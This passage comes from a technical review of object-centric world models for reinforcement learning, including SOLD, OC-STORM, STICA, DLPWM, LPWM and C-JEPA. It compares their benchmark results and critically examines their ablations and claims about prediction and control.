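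Annotation also solves the slot identity problem, because a person decides once that the first vector is the ball. When Cutie loses an object, Zhang and colleagues set its vector to zero so that the world model does not fit noise. They compare the outlines to telling a new player the rules of a game. They also tried SAM, a general segmentation network, on *Hollow Knight* without outlines. It roughly separated the objects, but its segments did not match the characters and parts that matter in the game.

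However, a person must know in advance which objects matter, and this choice affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues left out the object that the player controls, scores dropped sharply. Including the brick wall in *Breakout* sometimes made the agent worse, probably because Cutie treats the wall as one object and misses the loss of single bricks. Cutie can also lose track of one of several identical characters. Tunnels and walls do not work well as objects, so OC-STORM also keeps the whole image as an extra vector. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) add in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that methods that depend on annotated masks cannot be used where no supervision is available. Wang and colleagues take a middle course in Dyn-O, using masks from the segmentation network SAM2 to guide which slot represents which object, while the model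 still learns the slots.

STICA needs neither annotation nor pretraining, and learns its slots from the same 100,000 steps of experience as its policy. Nishimoto and Matsubara make this possible by adding a learned background vector that stays the same at every time step. The decoder produces an image from this vector and adds it to the images it produces from the slots. The vector can represent whatever never changes, such as the horizon or the visible part of the vehicle, so the slots can represent what changes. Without it, one slot represented the background but also contained traces of the objects, and the other slots contained traces of the background.

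### How the systems predict objects and use them

SOLD's predictor is a transformer that alternates between two kinds of attention. In one, each slot attends only to its own past, which captures how an object moves by itself. In the other, the slots of one time step attend to each other, which captures interactions. The training loss compares the predicted slots $\hat Z_t$ with the slots that the encoder $e$ finds in the real frame, and the decoded image $\hat o_t$ with the real one:

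$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \Big( \|\hat Z_t - e(o_t)\|^2 + \|\hat o_t - o_t\|^2 \Big).$$

The model receives its own predictions as input during training, as SlotFormer does. It predicts a single future, and in an earlier version of the paper Mosbach and colleagues list this as a limitation for highly random environments.

In SOLD, the reward predictor, the critic and the actor each use a Slot Aggregation Transformer to turn a set of slots into one output. At every time step, a learned vector called the output token is added to the slots and attends to present and past slots. A small network then converts the token into a reward, a value or an action. The slots carry no labels for their order, so the output doesn't depend on which slot holds which object. A built-in bias favours recent time steps, but the actor can overcome it. In one pushing episode, the sphere marking the goal had been hidden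 for 15 steps, and the actor still attended to the slot from when it was last visible.

OC-STORM has a similar predictor, but its actor and critic are ordinary networks that take all the vectors joined together in a fixed order. Zhang and colleagues also tried an actor with attention. On *Pong* it learned to return the ball as quickly as the ordinary network, but then took much longer to learn to score. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that the best way to combine slots depended on the encoder.

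In STICA's predictor, the slots, the action and the latest reward are all separate inputs to one transformer. The encoder outputs the slots of each frame in a random order, so the training loss first pairs predicted slots with extracted ones by smallest distance, much as a planner does with its goal slots. The policy is another transformer with an output token, and it weights the slots by their estimated relevance. A small network gives each slot $k$ a score $p_k$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that its object matters for the decision. Nishimoto and Matsubara write the weighting as a product of matrices, which works out to two rules. The attention that the output token pays to slot $j$ is multiplied by $p_j$, and the attention that slot $i$ pays to slot $j$ is multiplied by

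$$p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

The network then rescales each row of attention weights to add up to one. Suppose the output token gives 40% of its attention to a green button, 40% to a yellow one and 20% to itself. If the green button scores 0.9 and the yellow one 0.1, the products are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.20, and after rescaling the green button gets 60% of the attention and the yellow one 7%. The second rule lets relevant objects exchange information while largely ignoring the rest. It multiplies the attention between two slots by 0.82 if both score 0.9, and by 0.18 if one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1.

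Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causal attention, but they note that the term refers to dependency between vectors, not causal inference. The scores come from training, and no experiment removes an object to test whether the right action changes. Vakhitov and colleagues reuse the mechanism and describe the scores as learned relevance weights, which is less likely to mislead.

### Tasks that require comparing objects

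Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on eight simulated tasks with a robot arm. In three of them the target always has the same colour, while in the other five the arm must compare objects to find the target, for example the reddest sphere or the block whose colour differs from all the others. An episode succeeds if the gripper or the block is within 5 centimetres of its goal at the last step. The comparison includes DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model trained to predict rewards and values without reconstructing images. A variant called "SOLD without slots" replaces the slot encoder with an ordinary image encoder that outputs one vector.

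| Task and target | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, fixed colour | 87.4% | 97.6% | 83.2% | 97.9% |
| Push, fixed colour | 97.1% | 72.7% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| Pick, fixed colour | 96.7% | 87.6% | 22.9% | 85.8% |
| Reach, reddest sphere | 45.6% | 79.1% | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Reach, odd colour out | 14.6% | 31.4% | 11.3% | 91.8% |
| Reach, only colour without a duplicate | 13.9% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 69.6% |
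| Push, odd colour out | 70.0% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 80.6% |
| Pick, odd colour out | 33.9% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 56.4% |

Mosbach and colleagues group the reddest-sphere task with the three fixed-colour tasks and report a narrow lead for SOLD, which averages 89.4% against 84.2% for TD-MPC2 and 81.7% for DreamerV3. But the reddest-sphere task requires a comparison, and without it DreamerV3 leads, averaging 93.7% to SOLD's 88.8%. On the five comparison tasks, SOLD averages 77.9% and DreamerV3 35.6%.

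This agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found for policies without a world model, where slots helped on comparison tasks but not on pushing. But difficulty with comparison doesn't fully explain DreamerV3's results. It found the odd block in 70% of the pushing episodes, yet succeeded in only 14.6% of the episodes where it just had to reach the odd sphere, which is worse than picking a sphere at random. Something other than comparing colours must have gone wrong in the reaching task, and Mosbach and colleagues don't say what.

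Each of these figures comes from three training runs, and on the last task the standard deviation is 36 points for DreamerV3 and 25 for SOLD, so the 22.5-point gap there may be noise. DreamerV3 was also limited to 12 million parameters to match SOLD. Nishimoto and Matsubara note that its performance rises steadily with size, up to 400 million parameters, so a larger version might close part of the gap.

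Mosbach and colleagues also ran SOLD on four standard tasks from other benchmarks. It always succeeded at pressing a button and hammering a nail, and earned returns of 497 at balancing a pole and 645 at spinning an object with a robotic finger. They give no scores for other methods on these tasks, so the results show only that slots can work in scenes that weren't designed around objects.

STICA's main tests use Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which the agent sees a small first-person image. In the Goal tasks, the agent drives to a green cylinder. In the Button tasks, it presses a green button among yellow ones while cubes move around. The target changes after each success, and the higher level of each task has more objects. The scores below are average returns over three training runs. TWM is the scene-centric transformer world model that STICA extends.

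| Task | TWM | DreamerV3 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, point vehicle | 9.89 | 19.13 | 13.63 |
| Goal 2, point vehicle | 8.87 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Goal 1, car | 16.89 | 16.32 | 17.09 |
| Goal 2, car | 17.25 | 15.30 | 18.27 |
| Button 1, point vehicle | 2.79 | 4.01 | 11.52 |
| Button 2, point vehicle | 0.23 | 4.16 | 5.97 |
| Button 1, car | 3.79 | 5.20 | 9.65 |
| Button 2, car | 7.40 | 3.87 | 9.25 |

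STICA's overall mean is 12.38, against 10.20 for DreamerV3. The whole advantage comes from the Button tasks, where STICA averages 9.10 and DreamerV3 4.31. On the Goal tasks, DreamerV3 is slightly ahead, 16.10 to 15.66. In the Button tasks, the target is one of several similar objects, so the pattern resembles SOLD's. Safety Gym also counts how often an agent hits hazards, but Nishimoto and Matsubara report only the return, so it is unclear whether STICA drives more safely.

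They also ran three of the tasks that Yoon and colleagues designed. STICA moved to a blue square in 73.7% of episodes, compared with 72.7% for TWM and 67.7% for DreamerV3. It touched a target cube with a robotic finger in 86.7% of episodes, compared with 77.2% for TWM and 69.7% for DreamerV3. Its largest relative gain was in pushing a square to a corner, where it succeeded in 33.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for TWM and 15.6% for DreamerV3. Most slot encoders failed at this task in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. STICA's success rate is still low, but it had 100,000 steps to learn, compared with 2 million for their policies.

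Nishimoto and Matsubara left out the two comparison tasks because those tasks don't suit causal attention. This is presumably because every object matters in a comparison, so the relevance weights have little to suppress. The evidence for STICA therefore doesn't cover the kind of task on which other researchers found the largest benefit from slots.

### Atari and Hollow Knight

Zhang and colleagues tested OC-STORM on 26 Atari games, with five training runs per game and 100,000 steps of experience in each run. Because games use different scoring scales, researchers convert the results to human-normalised scores, where 0% is a random player and 100% is a human player. OC-STORM's mean score was 134.8%, compared with 114.2% for STORM, but its median was only slightly higher, at 43.8% compared with 42.5%.

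OC-STORM scored higher than STORM in 18 games and lower in 7, and both scored zero in *Freeway*. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The table lists the games where the human-normalised score changed by more than 10 percentage points.

| Game | STORM | OC-STORM | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Krull* | 6,522 | 9,715 | +299 |
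| *Boxing* | 81 | 92 | +92 |
| *Road Runner* | 14,841 | 20,482 | +72 |
| *Breakout* | 41 | 52 | +39 |
| *Kangaroo* | 3,512 | 4,218 | +24 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 20,046 | 24,988 | +22 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 79,196 | 84,111 | +20 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,490 | 2,401 | +14 |
| *Q\*bert* | 2,910 | 4,546 | +12 |
| *Bank Heist* | 990 | 1,075 | +12 |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 11,434 | 6,441 | −17 |
| *Assault* | 1,377 | 1,270 | −21 |
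| *James Bond* | 408 | 347 | −22 |
| *Gopher* | 5,307 | 4,457 | −39 |

The smaller gains were in *Pong*, *Chopper Command*, *Asterix*, *Alien*, *Demon Attack*, *Up'n Down*, *Amidar* and *Seaquest*, and the smaller losses were in *Battle Zone*, *Frostbite* and *Private Eye*. *Krull* accounts for more than half of the increase in the mean. The average gain is 20.6 points over all 26 games, but 9.5 points without *Krull*.

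Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DreamerV3 in place of STORM. Adding the object vectors raised the mean from 106.6% to 119.4%, with scores rising in 19 games and falling in 6, so the benefit does not depend on one architecture. The jump in *Krull* did not carry over to DreamerV3, whose score there fell slightly, from 7,111 to 7,060.

The benefit also depends on whether the segmentation works. In the 13 games where Cutie or SAM2 could reliably find every object that matters, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other 13 it rose from 80.8% to 83.4%. *Gopher*, the game with the largest loss, belongs to the second group, since its tunnels cannot be encoded as objects. But scores also fell in *James Bond* and *Battle Zone*, which are in the first group.

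Other world models that don't represent objects reach similar or better mean scores under the same limit on experience. DIAMOND, which predicts images with a diffusion model, scores 145.9%, and Δ-IRIS, a transformer model, scores 138.3%. DIAMOND needs about 2.9 days per game on one graphics processor, Δ-IRIS about 1.0, and OC-STORM about 0.2. DreamerV3's originally published scores average 128.2%, compared with 106.6% for the smaller configuration that Zhang and colleagues ran.

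Small objects should be harder to learn in *Hollow Knight* than in Atari games, because its graphics are richer and include moving scenery and effects that have nothing to do with the fight. Zhang and colleagues trained three agents per boss, each for 100,000 steps (about three hours of play), and evaluated each agent in 20 fights.

| Boss | Return, STORM | Return, OC-STORM | Fights won, STORM | Fights won, OC-STORM |
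|---|---|---|---|---|
| God Tamer | 35.0 | 41.7 | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Hornet Protector | 28.1 | 32.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Mage Lord | 19.6 | 28.0 | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| Mantis Lords | 33.2 | 35.2 | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Mawlek | 36.9 | 37.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Pure Vessel | 8.9 | 15.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pure Vessel, 400,000 steps | 25.3 | 35.0 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Return rose against every boss, but wins rose clearly against only two, Hornet Protector and Mage Lord, and fell against God Tamer. The agent is rewarded for each hit it lands, not for winning, so it can land more hits and still lose more fights. With 60 fights per method, the drop against God Tamer from 42 wins to 33 could also be chance. Against Pure Vessel, one of the game's hardest bosses, the best win rate was only 13.3%, after four times the usual training.

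### What the objects contributed

Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing. OC-STORM adds object vectors, but it also gives the agent a sharper image and the outputs of Cutie, a large pretrained network. STORM works on 64 by 64 pixels and learns everything from scratch. To test whether the form of the object information matters, Zhang and colleagues gave STORM Cutie's masks instead of its vectors. The mean human-normalised score fell to 107.2%, below plain STORM. They attribute this partly to the masks' low resolution and to noise that makes the masks hard to predict. If resolution matters that much, part of the gain from the vectors may come from the enlarged image that Cutie processes. Giving STORM Cutie's features for the whole image, without dividing it into objects, would separate the effect of the objects from that of the larger image, but they did not report this test.

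Vectors from SAM2 raised the mean only to 124.6%, although SAM2 does better on video segmentation benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its vectors, which it uses for classification, lose information about the objects' positions. To check whether the vectors keep any of this information, they trained a decoder on *Boxing* to redraw the screen from only the two fighters' vectors. The decoder could do this with either network's vectors, but it needed more training with SAM2's.

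SOLD without slots keeps SOLD's design except for the encoder, and it did worse than SOLD on all eight tasks. But it is a weak scene-centric model, so this comparison makes the contribution of the slots look larger than it is. It also did worse than DreamerV3 on all eight tasks, including the fixed-colour ones, where DreamerV3 beat SOLD at pushing and picking. On picking up a block of a fixed colour, it succeeded in 22.9% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 96.7%. Mosbach and colleagues also enlarged its networks to compensate for the single vector, so it has about 60 million parameters to SOLD's 12 million. Comparing SOLD with DreamerV3 is fairer to the scene-centric side, but those two models also differ in their predictors, critics and actors.

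STICA has the most informative ablation. On two Button tasks, Nishimoto and Matsubara started from TWM and added the parts in stages:

1. Replacing the single-vector world model with the object-centric one, while keeping TWM's policy and value networks, gave only a marginal improvement.
2. Replacing the policy and value networks with transformers that read the slots gave a noticeable gain.
3. Separating the background gave a modest gain.
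4. Adding causal attention gave a substantial one.

Most of STICA's advantage therefore comes from the policy and value networks, not from predicting objects separately. The slots are still necessary, because a transformer can't weight objects individually unless the state represents them separately. The evidence is limited to training curves on two tasks, both ones where STICA leads by a wide margin. On the Goal tasks, where it barely leads or loses, the networks and the object prediction might contribute differently.

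### Prediction without a measurement

All three studies present the world model as the reason for better policies, but none reports how accurate its rollouts are, so their prediction error can't be compared with that of DreamerV3, STORM or TWM. The papers include example images, though these are not a random sample. Mosbach and colleagues show 50 frames predicted from a single real one, in which the arm and the blocks move much as they do in the simulator. Nishimoto and Matsubara show rollouts in which a purple cube leaves the view and comes back. Zhang and colleagues show a frame in which STORM omits the boss.

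Without such figures, two explanations for the higher returns remain possible. The object-centric model may predict better, so that the policy trains on more realistic rollouts. Or its predictions may be no better, and the policy may learn more easily because its input already separates the objects. Yoon and colleagues' results support the second explanation for comparison tasks, because their slot policies succeeded there without a world model. STICA's ablation also supports the second explanation.

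A direct test for SOLD would be to train a model-free policy on the same slots with the same experience. If that policy matched SOLD on the odd-colour tasks, the gain would come from the representation, and training in imagination would at most reduce the data needed. Comparing the error in the target block's predicted position between SOLD and the version without slots would show whether the more accurate model also gives the better policy. It may not, since the particle model that Ferraro and colleagues trained predicted well but still performed worse than DreamerV3.

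## Good prediction and worse control: latent particles in DLPWM and LPWM

Ferraro and colleagues measured how accurately an object-centric model, DLPWM, predicted images, trained a policy inside it, and compared both results with DreamerV3's. This comparison is missing for SOLD, OC-STORM and STICA. DLPWM describes a scene with latent particles instead of slots, and their explanation for its weaker policies depends on how those particles work.

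### How an encoder learns particles

Daniel and Tamar (2022), in *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles*, introduced particles with two parts, a position in the image and a vector for the appearance of the region around it. Their video model, *DDLP* (2023), gave particles more parts and a transformer that predicts how they move. LPWM, which Daniel and colleagues built on DDLP, uses these parts:

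- position, two coordinates between −1 and 1;
- size, the height and width of a box around the object;
- depth, one number that decides which particle covers which (it need not match real distance, because the model sees only flat colour images);
- transparency, one number between 0 and 1, where, despite the name, 0 means invisible and 1 means fully visible;
- appearance, a short vector, which has four numbers in the robot tests described below.

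Each particle in those tests therefore has 10 numbers. An image is represented by 64 particles, or 640 numbers, plus a few for a separate background particle. That is close to the 512 numbers of a four-slot model.

The particles come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder-decoder model whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over states instead of a single state.

1. The model cuts the image into patches, and a small network computes a heatmap for each patch. A softmax turns the heatmap into probabilities, and their average position becomes a first guess for the particle.
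2. Another network looks at a window around that guess. It outputs a correction to the position, together with the size and transparency.
3. A third network looks at a window fitted to the estimated size and outputs the appearance.
4. An attention layer compares all the particles to estimate their depths.
5. The decoder draws each particle as a small picture with a mask, puts it in its place and blends the pictures with the background.

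The variance of the heatmap also indicates how reliable a particle is. For a heatmap over three positions, −1, 0 and 1, probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average position of 0 and a variance of 0.2, while equal probabilities give the same average but a variance of 0.67. Sharp peaks, which have low variance, usually mark objects, corners or edges, so during training the decoder draws only the particles with the lowest variance.

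Where particles overlap, the decoder weights them by mask, transparency and depth. If a gripper at depth −2 and a cube at depth 2 are both fully visible at one pixel, the pixel shows mostly gripper. The weights are $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ for the gripper and $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ for the cube, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

For a single image $x$ with reconstruction $\hat x$, the training loss is roughly

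$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \beta \sum_m \theta_m^2.$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over particles, $p$ is a fixed prior, $\theta_m$ is the transparency of particle $m$, and the KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The last term penalizes visible particles, so the model has to cover the scene with a few of them, and these end up on objects. Without this term, the model could leave one visible particle in the middle of every patch, which would amount to an ordinary grid of patches.

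In a video, the predictor's output replaces the fixed prior from the second frame on. The KL term then trains the predictor to match the encoder and pushes the encoder towards particles that are easy to predict. Slot models such as SlotFormer lack this second effect because they train the slots before the predictor.

### From DDLP to DLPWM

Ferraro and colleagues turned DDLP into a world model for reinforcement learning by giving the predictor the agent's actions, adding a reward predictor, and training a DreamerV3-style actor and critic on imagined rollouts.

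The reward in a reaching task depends on the distance between gripper and cube, and no single particle contains that distance. DLPWM therefore has an aggregator, a network that combines all the particles into one vector. Ferraro and colleagues tried a graph neural network, in which each particle is a node and an extra node collects information from all of them. They also tried a transformer modelled on SOLD's. The reward predictor, the actor and the critic each have their own aggregator.

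DLPWM was tested in a simulator with a robot arm. In the cube-lifting task, the arm receives reward for reaching the cube, more for grasping it and the most for lifting it. The Generalization Arena, a variant built for the study, replaces the cube with a cube, ring or L-shaped piece in red, blue or green. Seven of the nine combinations appeared in training, and the other two were kept for testing. Each shape and colour in those two had appeared in training, but not together.

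They trained both world models for 50,000 steps on recorded data, with two random seeds, and scored them on 10 evaluation episodes. The table gives LPIPS (lower is better).

| Scenes | Reconstruction, DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, DLPWM | 15-step prediction, DreamerV3 | 15-step prediction, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Arena, familiar combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
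| Arena, new combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructs better than DreamerV3 on LPIPS in every row. On SSIM it is ahead in the arena and slightly behind on cube lifting (0.976 against 0.979). After 15 predicted steps its lead is gone or too small to separate from noise, so "good prediction" here means no worse than DreamerV3's. On cube lifting, DLPWM's error doubles between reconstruction and prediction, while DreamerV3's grows by 60%. This faster decline is a bad sign for a policy that learns from rollouts of about this length.

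New combinations were no harder than familiar ones for either model, so the arena was a weak test of whether particles give an advantage.

After the offline phase, Ferraro and colleagues trained the policy online while the world model kept learning. With either aggregator, the policy learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but then struggled to grasp and lift it. DreamerV3 earned more reward. They reported returns only for cube lifting, so they did not test their original hypothesis that particles help a policy with new combinations of shape and colour.

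### What happens to a particle near the gripper

To find the cause, Ferraro and colleagues located 39 moments in the 10 evaluation episodes when the arm touched its target. They aligned the episodes at those moments and plotted how much each object's position, size and appearance changed from frame to frame. All three changed noticeably around contact. Changes after contact are expected, because the arm pushes or lifts the object, but these began up to 10 frames earlier, when the arm was only close. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that these disturbances, and particles occasionally switching from one object to another, corrupt what the policy sees just when it has to close the gripper.

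The encoder's design could explain the early changes that Ferraro and colleagues found. LPWM estimates a particle's size and position from a window whose sides are an eighth or a quarter the length of the image's. If DLPWM's windows are similar, the gripper would enter the cube's window before touching the cube. The network would then estimate position and size from a picture that contains both, which would shift the window that the appearance network receives.

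Whether the disturbance explains the failed grasps is much less certain. The evidence is a coincidence in time, from policies trained with two seeds. Ferraro and colleagues did not compare contacts that led to a grasp with contacts that did not. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with DreamerV3, whose state for the whole scene must change whenever the arm moves, yet whose policy did better. A policy can cope with a representation that changes near contact if it changes in the same way every time. Irregular changes would hurt it, but the averages over 39 contacts do not distinguish them from regular ones.

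At least three other causes fit the same learning curves:

- The reward predictor may be wrong about grasping, since the published scores cover only images. If the model underestimates the reward for a grasp, the policy has no reason to attempt one.
- The aggregator may lose the details that grasping needs. In the pushing task of Yoon and colleagues, even true object states were almost useless to a policy that combined them with a transformer. But SOLD uses a similar transformer and picked up blocks of a fixed colour in 86% of episodes, so this cannot be a general rule.
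- Imagined contacts may be inaccurate in ways that whole-image scores hardly register, such as the cube slipping out of the gripper.

A cleaner test would replace the cube's particle with its true position and size for the 10 frames before contact and keep everything else the same. If the policy then learned to grasp, the disturbance would be the cause of the earlier failure to grasp.

Ferraro and colleagues proposed a remedy but left it for future work. The policy would receive, next to each raw particle $z_t$, a smoothed copy

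$$\bar z_t = \rho\,\bar z_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,z_t,$$

and optionally the difference between them. Smoothing removes short disturbances, but the ones they measured last about 10 frames. With $\rho = 0.9$, a constant error lasting 10 frames moves the smoothed copy 65% of the way to the wrong value. With $\rho = 0.99$, it moves the copy only 10% of the way, but the copy then needs 69 frames to cover half the distance when the cube really moves. The raw particle still shows fast movement, along with the corruption, so the policy would have to learn when to trust which. The remedy suits flicker better than a slow drift as the arm approaches.

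### LPWM: one latent action per particle

Daniel and colleagues changed the particle model to make it work on real video, and their changes also bear on this problem. DDLP tracks a chosen set of particles from frame to frame, which assumes small movements between frames and leaves no particle for an object that enters later. LPWM assigns each particle to a fixed patch, so it needs no tracking. Each particle can move only a limited distance from its patch, and when an object travels further, its features pass to the neighbouring particles. This prevents a particle from drifting to a distant object, but a lifted cube still passes from one particle to another as it rises.

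The other change is to the latent action, a vector that summarises what changed between two frames. Models use latent actions because, in a video without recorded actions, the past does not determine whether a gripper goes left or right. Earlier models infer one latent action for each pair of frames. LPWM infers a separate latent action of seven numbers for every particle, so the gripper can go left while a ball rolls right. Two parts of the network estimate these latent actions. One receives the next frame, infers what happened, and supplies the latent actions during training. The other, the latent policy, receives only the present and the past, and the loss pulls the two estimates together. To generate a future, the model draws latent actions from the latent policy. The user can also condition the model on robot actions, a sentence or a goal image.

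The main comparison was with DVAE, a version of the same network that uses ordinary patches instead of particles. On Sketchy, a collection of real robot videos, LPWM had an LPIPS error of 0.070, against 0.113 for DVAE and 0.275 for the slot model PlaySlot. With the robot's recorded actions as input, LPWM scored 0.083 and DVAE 0.111. On Bridge, a collection of real robot videos with written instructions, LPWM had a Fréchet video distance of 47.8, against 146.9 for DVAE. This metric compares the distribution of generated videos with that of real ones, and lower is better.

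Particles made little difference in simpler scenes such as the PHYRE puzzles, where LPWM scored 0.048 and DVAE 0.047. For videos without recorded actions, the model infers the latent actions from the real future frames and then reconstructs the video from them, so the LPIPS scores measure how well the latent actions describe a movement, not how well the model predicts it.

On the small BAIR benchmark, LPWM's Fréchet distance of 89.4 is better than seven of 14 published video generators and worse than the other seven. Daniel and colleagues present this as a success for a model with about 100 million parameters, which is reasonable. However, LPWM needs videos with little camera movement and recurring kinds of scene.

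### Imitation with LPWM

In LPWM's control tests, the agent imitates recorded behaviour, without using reward or search. Daniel and colleagues first run the frozen model over recorded trajectories to get the latent actions, then train a small transformer to translate the latent actions of all particles into one robot action. At test time, the agent receives a goal image. The latent policy proposes latent actions that lead towards the goal, and the dynamics model rolls them out. The agent carries out the translated actions, then observes the scene again.

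The rollout itself matters. Translating the latent policy's proposals directly gave worse results than first predicting the particles and then inferring the latent actions from their predicted movement. Daniel and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch with the training data or noise in the proposals.

In PandaPush, a simulated arm pushes one to three cubes to the places shown in a goal image. The table gives success rates over five seeds. The other methods trained a separate policy for each number of cubes, while LPWM used one model for all three cube counts.

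| Method | Input | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Whole-image code | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Diffuser | Whole-image code | 36.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| EIT+BC | Pretrained particles | 89.0% | 14.6% | 14.0% |
| EC Diffusion Policy | Pretrained particles | 88.7% | 38.8% | 66.8% |
| EC Diffuser | Pretrained particles | 94.8% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| LPWM | Its own particles | 92.7% | 74.0% | 62.1% |

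Particles clearly help once there is more than one cube, since both methods without them almost always fail. But they are not sufficient: EIT+BC uses them and scores only 14%. Daniel and colleagues write that LPWM outperforms everything except EC Diffuser, but with three cubes EC Diffusion Policy has a higher average than LPWM. Its standard deviation there is 17 points, so it is uncertain which of the two is better. EC Diffuser's lead over LPWM is clear, at 27 points.

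The second environment, OGBench-Scene, has a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube. Pressing a button locks or unlocks other objects, so a task can require several steps in the right order. The training data are unstructured play rather than demonstrations of the tasks. GCIVL and HIQL learn a value function from the same kind of data, without a world model.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
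|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 84% | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| HIQL | 80% | 81% | 61% | 20% | 3% | 49% |
| LPWM | 100% | 6% | 89% | 3% | 0% | 40% |

LPWM has the best score on two tasks, but HIQL has the best average. LPWM scores perfectly on task 1 and fails on task 2, although the same model made the predictions for both. Imitation can only reproduce behaviour that the data contain, and play data rarely contain the whole route to a distant goal. For that reason, Daniel and colleagues suggest combining LPWM with a value function. They leave reward prediction to future work.

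These results are weak evidence on whether better prediction gives better control. The success rates come from two simulated environments and the video scores from other datasets, so prediction and control cannot be compared on the same task. Only the video tests include DVAE, the comparison that would show what the particles add to the world model. Daniel and colleagues also did not test LPWM with a planner, and a search would be slow. One 15-frame rollout in OGBench-Scene takes about 35 trillion arithmetic operations, so a CEM search with 9,000 plans would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. At a quadrillion operations per second, that is about five minutes for one decision.

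### Particles without imagined rollouts

Particles can support tasks that involve grasping. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act from images, using recorded data and pretrained particles of the same generation as DDLP's. The tasks include picking up and placing cubes, stacking them, and pushing Tetris-like blocks into position.

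Haramati and colleagues' system learns a policy and a value function $V(s,g)$, which estimates how close state $s$ is to goal $g$. A separate diffusion model proposes intermediate states, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent discards proposals that are too far away according to the value function, picks the remaining one closest to the goal, and heads toward it for a fixed number of steps. If the current state is already closer to the goal than the chosen proposal, the agent heads straight for the goal. Haramati and colleagues describe this as a form of model predictive control that searches over states instead of actions. The diffusion model predicts a future state in one jump, which avoids the errors that build up over a step-by-step rollout.

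Because the proposals consist of particles, they tend to change only one or a few objects at a time, such as moving only the blue cube, which makes the policy's task easier. On the hardest task, the agent's success rate was more than 2.5 times as high with the proposals as without them. Both versions of the agent used particles, so this gain measures the effect of adding the proposals, not of using particles.

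For DLPWM, such agents count against the idea that particles become useless when a gripper comes near, but they don't rule it out, because the training data, tasks and algorithms all differ. The policies of Haramati and colleagues and the PandaPush methods learned from recorded trajectories, using particles learned beforehand, whereas DLPWM's actor learned from the model's own predictions of contact while the encoder was still changing. These two differences are at least as likely to have caused the failed grasps as the disturbance before contact.

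## Learning how objects affect one another: C-JEPA, Do-JEPA and FIOC-WM

The policies trained inside DLPWM reached the cube but struggled to grasp it, and grasping depends on contact. Contact is rare in most recordings, so an ordinary prediction loss gives it little weight. In a 100-frame clip where two balls roll across a table and collide once, a predictor that continues each ball's motion from the last few frames goes wrong only around the collision, in perhaps two frames. The equivalent shortcut in PushT is to predict that the block stays still, but a plan's success depends on the few steps in which the pusher moves the block.

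A model that divides the scene into slots can still take the shortcut, because a slot's future is easiest to predict from its own past. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes dividing the state into objects from capturing how interventions change it. A passive predictor can learn that two events tend to occur together without learning what would happen if an agent changed one of them.

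### Hiding an object's past

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec et al., ICML 2026) discourages the shortcut by changing the predictor's input during training. Its model, C-JEPA, takes slots from a frozen encoder, usually VideoSAUR, and trains only the predictor, a transformer that attends to a whole window of frames at once. On PushT, the window has three past frames and one future frame. Each frame has six 128-dimensional vectors, four for the slots, one for the action and one for proprioception.

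An ordinary predictor sees the past and fills in the future. C-JEPA also removes the past of a few randomly chosen slots, except for the first frame $t_0$. In place of slot $i$ at a later time $\tau$, the transformer receives

$$\tilde z^i_\tau = \phi(z^i_{t_0}) + e_\tau,$$

where $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ is a learned vector that marks the time. The first frame has to stay because the transformer treats the slots as an unordered set, and without it the transformer couldn't tell which object is missing.

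Suppose training hides the block after the first frame. The predictor still receives the pusher in all of the first three frames, along with the actions. It must infer the block's position in frames two and three and predict it in frame four. A single frame shows no motion, so the predictor can't extrapolate the block's own movement. If the pusher ran into the block, the evidence for the block's new position is in the pusher's slots.

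With $t$ as the present frame and $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of hidden slots, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\;\sum_{t_0<\tau\le t}\big\|\hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau\big\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{\tau>t}\big\|\hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to fill in the hidden past, and the second trains it on ordinary forward prediction. C-JEPA uses no decoder or reconstruction. At test time it receives the full history, so a planner uses it like any other predictor.

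### What the theorem proves about causes

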